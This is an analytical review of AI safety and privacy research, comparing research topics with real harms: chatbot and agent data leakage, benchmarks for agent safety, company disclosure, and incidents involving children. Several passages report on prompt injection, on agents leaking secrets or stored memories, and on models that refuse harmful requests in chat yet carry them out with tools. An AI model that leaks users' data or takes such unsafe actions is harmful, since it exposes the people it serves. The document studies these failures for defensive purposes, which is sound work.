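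Another problem is that the study counted federated learning and encrypted computation as research on chat leakage because they could, in principle, keep conversations away from a company's servers. But the original federated learning paper dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Someone who used the technique in 2019 to train a model on scans from several hospitals wasn't choosing to study chatbots instead of agents. The 43.6% is better read as the share of papers whose methods might help with chat leakage.

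On that reading, researchers seem to have paid less attention to chat leakage than the figure first suggests. Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge that few of these techniques deal with confusing consent forms or court orders to keep conversations. Encrypted computation can also be too slow or expensive to use.

Some privacy techniques have not reached users. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 papers on protecting what people type into chatbots with 11 publicly available tools. None of the tools used differential privacy, which was common in the papers. Nearly half of the tools ran a model on the user's machine, and the rest removed sensitive words or relied on protected hardware. More than half of the papers didn't discuss their limitations.

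The count may also miss research on agents because of how its authors described it. A paper on prompt injection was counted only if GPT-4.1 judged it to be about privacy. A defence that stops an attacker from hijacking an agent could prevent data theft as well as unwanted payments, but the paper's abstract might mention only security. Work on agent security has grown rapidly since 2023, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026).

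Some researchers were early to test whether models can keep secrets. Mireshghallah and six colleagues released one such test, *ConfAIde*, in 2023. In one task, a model has to summarise a meeting in which colleagues planned a surprise party for Alice, and then write Alice's to-do list. The model gives away the secret if the list reminds her to attend the party. Mireshghallah reports that in one part of the test, GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95% of the time and GPT-4 22% of the time. The same kind of mistake appeared a year later in OpenAI's Secret Santa demonstration.

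The first papers on context leakage appeared before the risk emerged. The topic may well have become a substantial share of research only afterward, but we can't tell from the published figures how long that took.

### Was memorization the wrong thing to study?

Mireshghallah and Li think the privacy danger from a model's main training data is overstated. A model usually has to see a passage several times before anyone can extract it word for word, and much of the text is public anyway. In a talk in December 2025, Mireshghallah offered to bet money that privacy risks would not come from memorization.

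Mireshghallah and Li make an exception for fine-tuning, in which a company further trains an existing model on a smaller dataset, often from its own users. Training repeats each record more often, so the model is more likely to memorize it. They cite a study in which fine-tuning raised the memorization rate from 0–5% to 60–75%, and they call this risk understudied. Giving memorization less attention looks reasonable for a sentence that appeared once on a public web page, but less safe when a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient notes.

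Their figures don't separate the two, so part of the 48.4% may be research they want more of. Researchers also haven't fully explained how training data leaks from models. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* that attackers could still reconstruct training images extensively when a model had not memorized them by rote.

Whether privacy researchers should shift their attention also depends on how much harm each kind of incident does. Mireshghallah and Li measure what the research covers. They also give many real examples of leaked conversations and careless agents, but they don't count them.

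### Is the gap closing?

Privacy research has probably kept up in number of papers. The closest thing to a yearly count is in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews studies of the risks that arise when an assistant built around one user involves other people. For instance, the assistant might show one person's stored data to someone else who shares the account. The paper screened 3,470 records and kept 58 studies.

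| Year | Studies |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 15 |
| 2026, to September | 38 |

This growth is fast, but it doesn't show whether agent privacy makes up a larger share of privacy research, which has also been growing. The topic only partly matches agent privacy, because it excludes agents that affect only their own user and includes risks besides privacy.

In March 2026, *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* still described earlier work on privacy in language models as mostly about memorization and training data. Researchers proposing something new have a reason to describe earlier work that way, so this is only mild support for Mireshghallah and Li. Nobody seems to have published a reply to their paper or repeated their count with later data.

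Much of the new work concerns memory, which lets an assistant use what someone told it weeks ago. In *ForgetMeNot*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with unusual personal details and had them chat with each assistant. If an assistant later produced one of those details, the detail almost certainly came from the account's memory and not from general knowledge.

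On average, the list of memories that users could view omitted about 20% of what the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still revealed some of it. In a separate trial, Gemini disclosed stored details to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the tests used only two invented people.

Jarin and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic privacy audit of long-term memory across several commercial agents. Users were already complaining about how much ChatGPT remembered roughly two years earlier, in 2024. A study of ChatGPT's memory alone came sooner than the audit and found personal information in 28% of the entries.

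Researchers have also started to explain why agents leak. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested agents that research a question using both a company's private documents and the web. Each web search can reveal a little about the documents, and an outsider who sees enough searches can piece the information together. Training an agent only to do the task well made the leaks worse. Adding a reward for privacy reduced them without hurting performance. This supports Mireshghallah's view that models won't learn discretion just by getting better at their tasks, but it also suggests developers can train them to be more discreet.

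Two findings about longer use seem to conflict, but both can be true. Mireshghallah reports a test of memory in which leakage rose from zero to 20% over 50 queries. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which measures leaks during agents' tasks, found that the length of a task mattered less than what the agent decided to disclose. Each separate query is another chance for a model to reveal something, while a long task may involve only one or two decisions about what to share.

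At least two more studies of agent privacy appeared in October 2026, the same month as *AgentCIScope*. *Loose Lips* examines leaks in conversations between agents, and *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* examines risks that build up across separate sessions. Some of this work focuses less on defences. *AgentCIScope*, for example, only measures leaks. It also uses partly invented data and tests one agent at a time.

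*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains why older defences don't carry over easily to agents. A company could protect a simple chatbot by checking its final answer. An agent can also leak information through the searches it runs, the notes it saves and the messages it sends to other agents. Several harmless disclosures can add up to a harmful one, so checking each message separately may not help.

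The most promising defence in Lahjouji and Colaco's survey is information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and limits where data with that label can go. For example, if an agent uses a salary from a payroll file in a calculation, the result keeps the payroll label, and the system can stop the agent from emailing it to a customer. This was the only method they compared that covered both harmless pieces of data that combine into something sensitive and inferences drawn across several sessions.

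Research on agent privacy appears active but scattered among groups that rarely overlap, such as database specialists and people who study prompt injection. As of June 2026, no known benchmark followed an agent through databases, files, memory and messages under a single privacy policy. A company comparing two agents would have had to combine results from tests that each covered only part of the job.

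## Did safety research come late to AI agents?

An agent can do harm by leaking private data, deleting files, sending money to the wrong person or following instructions that a stranger planted in an email. Researchers had described several of these dangers by 2023, when language models were just starting to use tools. By 2024, the year Anthropic announced a model that could operate a computer, researchers were testing agents with real tools. At the end of 2025, most companies had published no safety results for their agents.

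### A timeline

AI systems moved from chat to action gradually. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift to papers from 2023 on language models that use tools and learn from the results. Products followed over the next two years. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 leading agents, 24 of which were released or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025.

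Programmers took up agents early. In a mid-2025 Stack Overflow survey of 49,000 people, about 31% of developers used them at least once a month and 38% had no plans to (Tech Brew, 2025). A year later, JetBrains (2026) found that about a quarter of senior developers generated more than 80% of their code with agents. The two surveys' questions differed, so their results don't give a growth rate. By a more direct measure from Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled from late 2025.

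OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people can run at home with access to their files and email, went viral in late January 2026 and gained millions of users within weeks, according to *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Deployment | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About six conference papers on the theory of ideal goal-seeking agents |
| 2023 | Language models start to use tools | First formal account of indirect prompt injection; safety research turns towards chat models |
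| 2024 | Anthropic announces computer use (October) | Safety benchmarks for agents, some with real tools |
| 2025 | Companies release many browser and coding agents | A broader benchmark with real tools (July) |
| 2026 | OpenClaw spreads (January); many senior developers hand most of their coding to agents (by August) | Benchmarks of long tasks (February), of the software around the model (April), of long sessions (June) and of the step from refusing to acting (October) |

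### The ideas came early

Theorists were writing about agent foundations and corrigibility years before anyone could buy an AI agent, but they studied idealised agents. A real agent is a language model inside ordinary software, with access to tools, stored notes and a person's passwords. The theory gave little guidance on which files a real agent should be able to open.

Security researchers studied practical attacks on agents. Wei and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues with the first formal account of indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach an agent through a web page, email or file. According to Wei and colleagues, the first confirmed case outside the laboratory was reported in December 2025. The research came about two years or more before that case, though earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

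Some of the remedies are older still. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers relevant to agent security, the oldest from 2016. Five describe general engineering methods, such as browser isolation, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Chen and colleagues found that research on agents had made little use of these methods, so having an idea in time didn't guarantee that anyone would turn it into a protection.

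### Why a safe chatbot can be an unsafe agent

In a typical chatbot test, the tester asks for something harmful in a single exchange, and the model either refuses or helps. An agent works in a loop. It reads the request, picks a tool, uses it, looks at the result and picks again. A model can therefore pass a chatbot test but fail a test of how it behaves as an agent.

One reason is that developers mostly train and test refusal as a way of writing. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, checked whether it carries over to actions. They wrote harmful requests in sets of three, one for plain chat and two for a model with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade or starts a bank transfer. Their main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

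divergence = refused requests that led to an unsafe action with tools ÷ all refused requests

The model Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools and ordinary prompts, it took an unsafe action on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. The rate for the other four models ranged from 10% to 29%.

The lowest figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was. The model used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but its action was unsafe every time it did. The 52% may be too harsh, because the prompts for the versions with tools named the tool to use, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not describe the agents people were using when the paper appeared in October 2026.

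Gupta and colleagues also found an internal signal associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented some unsafe actions, mostly because the models stopped using tools. A simple safety reminder in the standing instructions helped some models more than others, cutting the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

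Long tasks add a second problem. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing something unsafe at each step, and the steps are independent, then over n steps:

chance of at least one unsafe action = 1 − 0.99^n

If each step an agent takes has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe step is 9.6% over ten steps and 39.5% over fifty. Real steps aren't independent, and harm can also arise when no single step is unsafe. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) saw agents take steps that were each safe but together led to an unsafe outcome.

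An agent's behaviour can also change during a session, and in one experiment agents became safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models the same 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Every model was safer after 20 tasks, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B avoided harm 5.7% of the time at the start, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20.

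Most benchmarks present the harmful request first, so they probably overstate the danger from an agent that receives an openly harmful request after working for a while. Sun and colleagues guess that ordinary tasks bring out a more cautious "agent persona". Their result is compatible with that of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, because Sun's team used separate, openly harmful requests, whereas in the other study the harm could build up within one job.

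The software around the model may matter too. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools and memory. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases in one framework, 45.8% in another and 48.6% in the third. The benchmark has 120 cases, so the widest gap is about ten cases, and chance could explain much of it. The choice of model made a bigger difference. In the first framework, the attack success rate ranged from 40% to 75% across five models. Wei and colleagues had refined the attacks to make them hard to spot, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use.

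### When the tests arrived

Vijayvargiya and colleagues' benchmark, published in July 2025, gives an agent 356 tasks with a working browser, file system, command line and messaging tool, all sealed off from the outside world. They also list 24 earlier works, which helps to date earlier tests. All 24 are dated 2024 or 2025, though a few probably circulated sooner as preprints. Nine used real tools, and five of them are from 2024.

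The list is an imperfect record of agent testing. It includes *WildTeaming*, for example, which is about chatbots, and people who propose a new benchmark have a reason to stress what the old ones lacked. But it shows that some researchers were using real tools the same year Anthropic announced computer use.

Among tasks where the agent reached the risky point, a language model acting as judge found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% and o3-mini in 73%. In 35% to 49% of all tasks, the agent failed before that point, often because it couldn't log in or find its way around a website, so those tasks didn't test whether it would act unsafely. A separate check put o3-mini at 32% because it counted only actual damage, not unsafe attempts that failed.

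Whether the tests were late depends on what counts as a test and on when the clock starts.

| Research milestone | Date | Lag from first tool use (2023) | Lag from computer use (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal account of indirect prompt injection | 2023 | Less than a year | At least nine months early |
| Safety benchmarks with real tools | 2024 | About a year | Close to zero |
| Benchmark with real tools, honest and malicious users, and conversations over several turns | July 2025 | About two years | Nine months |
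| Security benchmark for harm that builds up across sessions | None found by April 2026 | More than two years | At least 18 months |

Broad safety tests of AI agents came late whichever of the two starting dates is used. The first tests with real tools came late only if we count from 2023, when few people had an agent.

The last row comes from *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for harm that starts in one session and shows up in a later one. By October 2026, some privacy researchers had begun to study risks across sessions. Researchers have studied longer tasks more, though not always in realistic conditions. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents plan safely over many steps, but it uses mock tools, which leave out some of what happens in deployment, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

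Surveys of papers can't establish when attention shifted to AI agents. Chu's survey and one by Chen and colleagues each include 31 papers from 2025, but those make up 27% of Chu's collection and 62% of the other. Chu also changed the entry rules partway through, requiring at least 20 citations for most preprints from before 2025 but letting later ones qualify by addressing a gap in the research. This would make recent growth look faster. One passage in Chu's survey gives 44 papers for January 2025 to April 2026, while its yearly figures add up to 53.

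Research on chatbots gave the field a head start on some of the dangers of agents. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that roughly two in five of the attacks already worked on ordinary language models and either carried over unchanged or became worse once the model had tools. About half of the attacks were specific to agents.

### Research and practice

Many companies were running simpler agents than the ones researchers were studying. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main results are based on 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot phase.

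Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for longer. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the main stages of the work in advance. For instance, one agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always checks coverage first, then medical necessity, then risk. Another writes reports on software faults for an engineer but can't change the software.

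By the earlier calculation, limiting an agent to ten steps instead of fifty would cut the chance of an unsafe action from 39.5% to 9.6%, before counting any benefit from human review. These companies had found a crude safety measure that needs no new research. In this respect, research on highly autonomous agents was ahead of practice.

Research offered less help with checking agents that do a particular company's work. Fifteen of the 20 teams used no benchmark, and 74% of the 31 survey respondents who answered the question relied on people to check results, though that percentage is rough because so few answered. The teams' reasons were that regulated businesses have little public data to test on and that tools may differ from one customer to the next. A mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may go unnoticed until the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

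The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed prioritised correct results over security and relied on measures such as read-only access to keep agents from causing harm. Yet 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Chen and colleagues' review suggests that researchers had not focused on running agents day to day. It includes 33 papers on attacks, defences and benchmarks, but only five on audits or operations.

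Pan and colleagues recruited participants mostly through their own professional networks and chose to study agents already in use. Their study ended before OpenClaw became popular. Someone who gives a personal assistant full access to a laptop may not limit it to ten steps. Staufer and colleagues found that users often have little chance to intervene once a browser agent has started a task.

Developers seem to have become less worried about agent security. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 44% strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents at work, down from 56% a year earlier. The drop may reflect better products, or developers may just have become more familiar with agents.

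### What companies disclosed

To see what the public could find out about AI agents, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, using information available up to 31 December 2025. They chose general-purpose agents that anyone could use without programming skills and that either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer.

| What the Index found | Agents (of 30) |
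|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often cited the safety of the underlying language model. Gupta and colleagues' results show that this isn't enough, because a model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out with tools.

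Only four of 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge statement from February 2026. Staufer and colleagues found no such evaluation and no third-party testing for Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that keeps working without asking for approval.

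A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Pan and colleagues' interviews show that companies check their agents, often by hand, and have no particular reason to publish the results. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but just 23% had replied in any form by publication, and only four companies offered substantive comments.

It can also be unclear who should do the testing. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model, so neither is well placed to evaluate the finished agent. This helps explain why companies that control both the model and the agent disclosed the most.

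Disclosure seems to have come last. At the end of 2025, four of the 30 leading agents in the Index (13%) had their own system card, far short of half, if that is the standard. This was 14 months after Anthropic announced computer use and at least a year after the first safety benchmarks with real tools. The Index is a snapshot, so it can't show whether companies became more open after the agent incidents of 2026.

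### A count that could date the shift

Neither Silva nor *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has a category for the safety of deployed agents, so these two large counts of safety papers can't show when the field turned to agents. Their nearest categories are agent foundations and multi-agent safety. A study of a single coding agent that deletes the wrong files fits neither category.

A useful count would sort safety papers by whether the researchers tested a model that only writes text, a model with simulated tools, an agent with real tools, or a product in use. Someone could start with the second project's published list of 2,328 papers. They would need to date each paper from when it first became public and add preprints, since 37 of the 50 papers in Chen and colleagues' review had appeared only in that form. People would also have to check the labels on a sample chosen to include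 many agent papers, because a random sample might contain very few.

The count should report agent safety papers as a share of safety research and as a share of research on agents, because the two can move in opposite directions. These figures are hypothetical:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent safety papers | 100 | 300 |
| All safety papers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All papers on agents | 2,000 | 8,000 |
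| Share of safety research | 10% | 20% |
| Share of agent research | 5% | 3.75% |

Safety researchers have turned towards agents, but agent research has grown even faster. The same may have happened in 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" that year as in the previous five years combined.

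## Do research topics match the harms that occur?

Research on a risk can begin in time and still be small compared with the harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with incidents that had already happened. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on areas where AI products had begun to cause harm and lawsuits. Both found that harms that depend on how people use AI, such as fraud and manipulation, got little attention, although their methods probably exaggerate some of the gaps.

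### Listed risks and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues worked with three collections:

- Developers' risks came from model cards, the pages that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the risks, and the team reduced them to 2,863 distinct ones.
- Researchers' risks came from the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.
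- Harms came from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports.

They then compared how each collection divides among seven categories. The first row below combines two of these categories, and its figure for researchers is the remainder after subtracting the other five from the total.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and failures of the system itself | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
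| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use and misinformation together made up 35% of incidents, but 23% of the risks researchers identified and 14% of those developers identified. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues suspect that experts miss such harms because the harms depend on what people decide to do with a model. One developer warned only that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which wouldn't help anyone prevent a scam.

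The evidence that research topics miss the harms that occur is stronger for developers than for researchers. Malicious use's share of researchers' work is only five points below its share of incidents. GPT-4o matched the repository's human labels 83% of the time, and the categories it most often assigned wrongly were malicious use and misinformation, so labelling errors could explain some of that gap. The misinformation gap is proportionally larger, at 6% of researchers' work against 13% of incidents.

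Frameworks and incident databases also count different things. A framework may list fraud once, no matter how many people study it, while a database can add an entry for every scam that reaches the news. A long list of environmental risks may just mean that researchers split that subject into many categories. The comparison therefore shows which risks researchers mention, not how much they study each one.

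Copying distorts the developers' figures. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, 52,983 still had the blank template, so a card may not mention fraud because nobody filled it in. The comparison also uses all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies, so a warning about bias on one popular model can count again each time someone adapts the model and keeps its card.

Rao and colleagues see the low share of research on fraud as a blind spot, but the high share on social and environmental harm as foresight, because slow harms seldom make the news. Both views are reasonable, so a mismatch between research topics and incidents isn't enough to show that researchers have the wrong priorities.

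### Deployment topics at companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

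They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-risk areas. After an adjustment for authorship, 67 of 1,527 corporate papers matched (4%), as did 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%).

| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
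| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

The columns add up to three more than the totals, probably because of rounding or because a few papers match two areas.

These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including papers on making models faster or more capable. Strauss and colleagues also report what share of papers in each area counts as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Those figures imply that about 114 of the 693 safety papers (after the same adjustment), or about 16%, dealt with a high-risk area. By that measure, the neglect looks less extreme than it does at 4%.

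The adjustment for authorship gives each institution credit for part of a paper:

institution's credit = its authors on the paper ÷ all authors on the paper

If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This stops a paper with dozens of authors from counting in full for every institution involved, but it also gives less weight to work done with outsiders. Suppose a company publishes two papers, one on alignment by five of its own staff and one on medicine by three of its staff and 17 hospital doctors. Half of the company's papers are medical, but the medical share of its credit is only 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13%. Strauss and colleagues give only adjusted figures for the eight areas, so the size of this effect is unknown.

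Keyword matching can count irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. The finance search used the terms "finance" and "financial", so it would count a paper on predicting share prices. The medical search terms included "hospital" and "clinician", but a paper about wrong diagnoses might mention only patients and doctors.

The choice of keywords most affects the finding that no paper covered addiction or the forming of relationships with AI. The listed behavioural terms were variants of "sycophancy" (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking". The list had no term for companions, attachment or loneliness, and "addictive" doesn't match "addiction". Strauss and colleagues also left out companies' system cards, some of which discuss persuasion. The subject was probably rare at these eleven institutions, but some researchers there may have studied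 it.

Companies' choices of topic probably influence other researchers too. The companies' papers received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

### Do commercial incentives explain the gap?

Strauss and colleagues think that companies have commercial reasons to avoid studying harm from their products. Companies are racing to release new products, and their research teams now work closely with product teams. Evidence that a chatbot manipulates people could help someone sue the company that made it. Companies also hold the records of how people use their products, so outsiders often can't do the research.

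Universities do better than companies on medicine and misinformation, but effects on behaviour make up only 0.4% of papers in both groups. This is rough evidence that commercial pressure isn't the main cause of the gaps, since universities have no chatbot to protect and should do much better if it were.

Universities may publish so little on behaviour because they lack usage data. A researcher can test a model on medical questions without the company's help, but can't easily see how millions of people come to depend on it. Researchers may also favour medical questions because many have known answers and are easier to score, an example of the streetlight effect.

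Companies most clearly outdid universities on accuracy, which covers coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Customers notice these errors, so the result fits a commercial motive. It fits less well with a fear of lawsuits, because hallucinations in legal work had already created a liability risk.

Secrecy may partly explain the drop in published research. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may be holding research back for competitive reasons. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, where secrecy is a less convincing explanation. The drop may also have occurred because databases were slow to add recent papers.

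Another possible cause is concern about catastrophe. In the version published in *IEEE Access*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) write that commercial pressures and concerns about existential risk have both taken precedence over deployment issues. These two causes are hard to separate. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell and may also make it less likely to escape human control.

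About one in six of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with one in eight at the universities, so companies don't neglect safety as a whole. Commercial incentives probably affect which safety problems companies write about, but they don't explain the low figures at universities. The most likely reason for those seems to be that data is hard to get and results are hard to score.

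### Present harms and catastrophes

People who study present harms and people who study catastrophes both complain that the field neglects their subject. Both can cite Silva's data, in which 11.3% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups and 1.3% are on the four topics closest to catastrophe. Much of the rest could support either complaint. For example, Strauss and colleagues might see a paper on training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests as laboratory work inspired by fears about the future, while someone who fears an AI takeover might see it as product improvement.

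One argument for studying present harms is that they are already happening. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that these harms can build up into more severe ones, such as damage to democracy. Critics of research on catastrophic risks also argue that it draws talent, money and attention away from people being harmed now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this the distraction argument.

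Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro object that the field distinguishes catastrophe from bias by who suffers rather than by how severe the harm is. Most AI companies' safety frameworks require action when a model could help build a weapon, but have no equivalent requirement for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

The case for catastrophes rests on scale. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". A risk doesn't have to threaten extinction for the argument to work:

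expected deaths per year = chance of the event in a year × deaths if it happens

Suppose an AI disaster would kill a million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If other AI harms kill 200 people a year, the disaster is the larger problem, but there is a 99% chance that a decade of incident reports would contain no sign of it.

The weakest part of this comparison is the 0.1% annual chance of disaster. If the true chance is 0.01%, the expected toll is 100 deaths and the present harms are larger. The two are equal at 0.02%. A decade without a disaster does little to show which figure is right, because it would be 99.0% likely at the higher chance and 99.9% likely at the lower one. People who disagree about the probability therefore need other evidence, such as what models can do in tests. They may also disagree about whether more research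 would reduce the danger, and about how to weigh harms that don't kill anyone.

Incident records are an imperfect measure of present harms as well. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that harms without a single triggering event, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, rarely enter the databases.

### Do the two groups learn from each other?

The dispute would matter less if each group used the other's findings. Silva cites several papers reporting that filters for toxic language and some kinds of alignment training harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. People who build safeguards need to know this, but the researchers presented the work as ethics research.

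Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences to see who works with whom. They used keywords to label each author as safety, ethics or mixed, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. If two groups of similar size chose partners at random, the figure would be about half.

The 83.1% figure may obscure the people most likely to carry ideas between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. But the overall figure is consistent with the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if every collaboration counted was between two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either excluded mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each of them to a side.

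Their other measures show a weaker divide. A chain of at most five co-authorships linked 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Cross-field pairs were therefore slightly more likely to be linked than pairs of ethics authors.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that links between the two fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields.

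Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers said about the other field, since people can learn from work without coauthoring papers with the researchers who did it. They used a language model to read the papers and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning that a paper neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor connected that field's concerns with its own.

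This high figure doesn't prove that findings don't pass between fields. A paper on fair lending has no need to discuss deceptive models, and a researcher can borrow a method without discussing the field it came from. The labels are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample, their agreement with the model on its two scores was 0.48 and 0.38 (kappa). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers.

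The two fields share some interests, including how to learn people's values and how to explain a model's decisions. Of the 59 papers that did most to connect them, 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to attacks. Ideas about values seem to move between the fields more easily than technical work on making models secure.

Separate conferences can't fully explain the divide between safety and ethics research. Silva found that the machine learning and language conferences published 97.1% of safety papers, but also 65.8% of ethics papers. The boundary also depends on how the fields are defined. In their earlier review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the largest cluster of terms in peer-reviewed safety research included trust and accountability, which many people would call ethics.

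### Incidents involving children

Harm to children is a useful test because both sides of the dispute would agree that it is serious. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18, and assigns each incident a single main cause.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
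|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

A third of the incidents (447) involved sexualization or sexual exploitation. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photos of classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so no safety setting on their own accounts would have protected them. Addiction or compulsive use was the main harm in 79 incidents, and self-harm in 69.

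Jiao and colleagues didn't count research papers, so finding a mismatch requires comparing their results with other studies. Their results include 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use, while the search by Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction, though it could easily have missed some. Research methods provide a better comparison. Deployment was the main cause of 59% of the incidents, while fewer than 1% of the safety papers in Silva's count used evidence from deployed systems.

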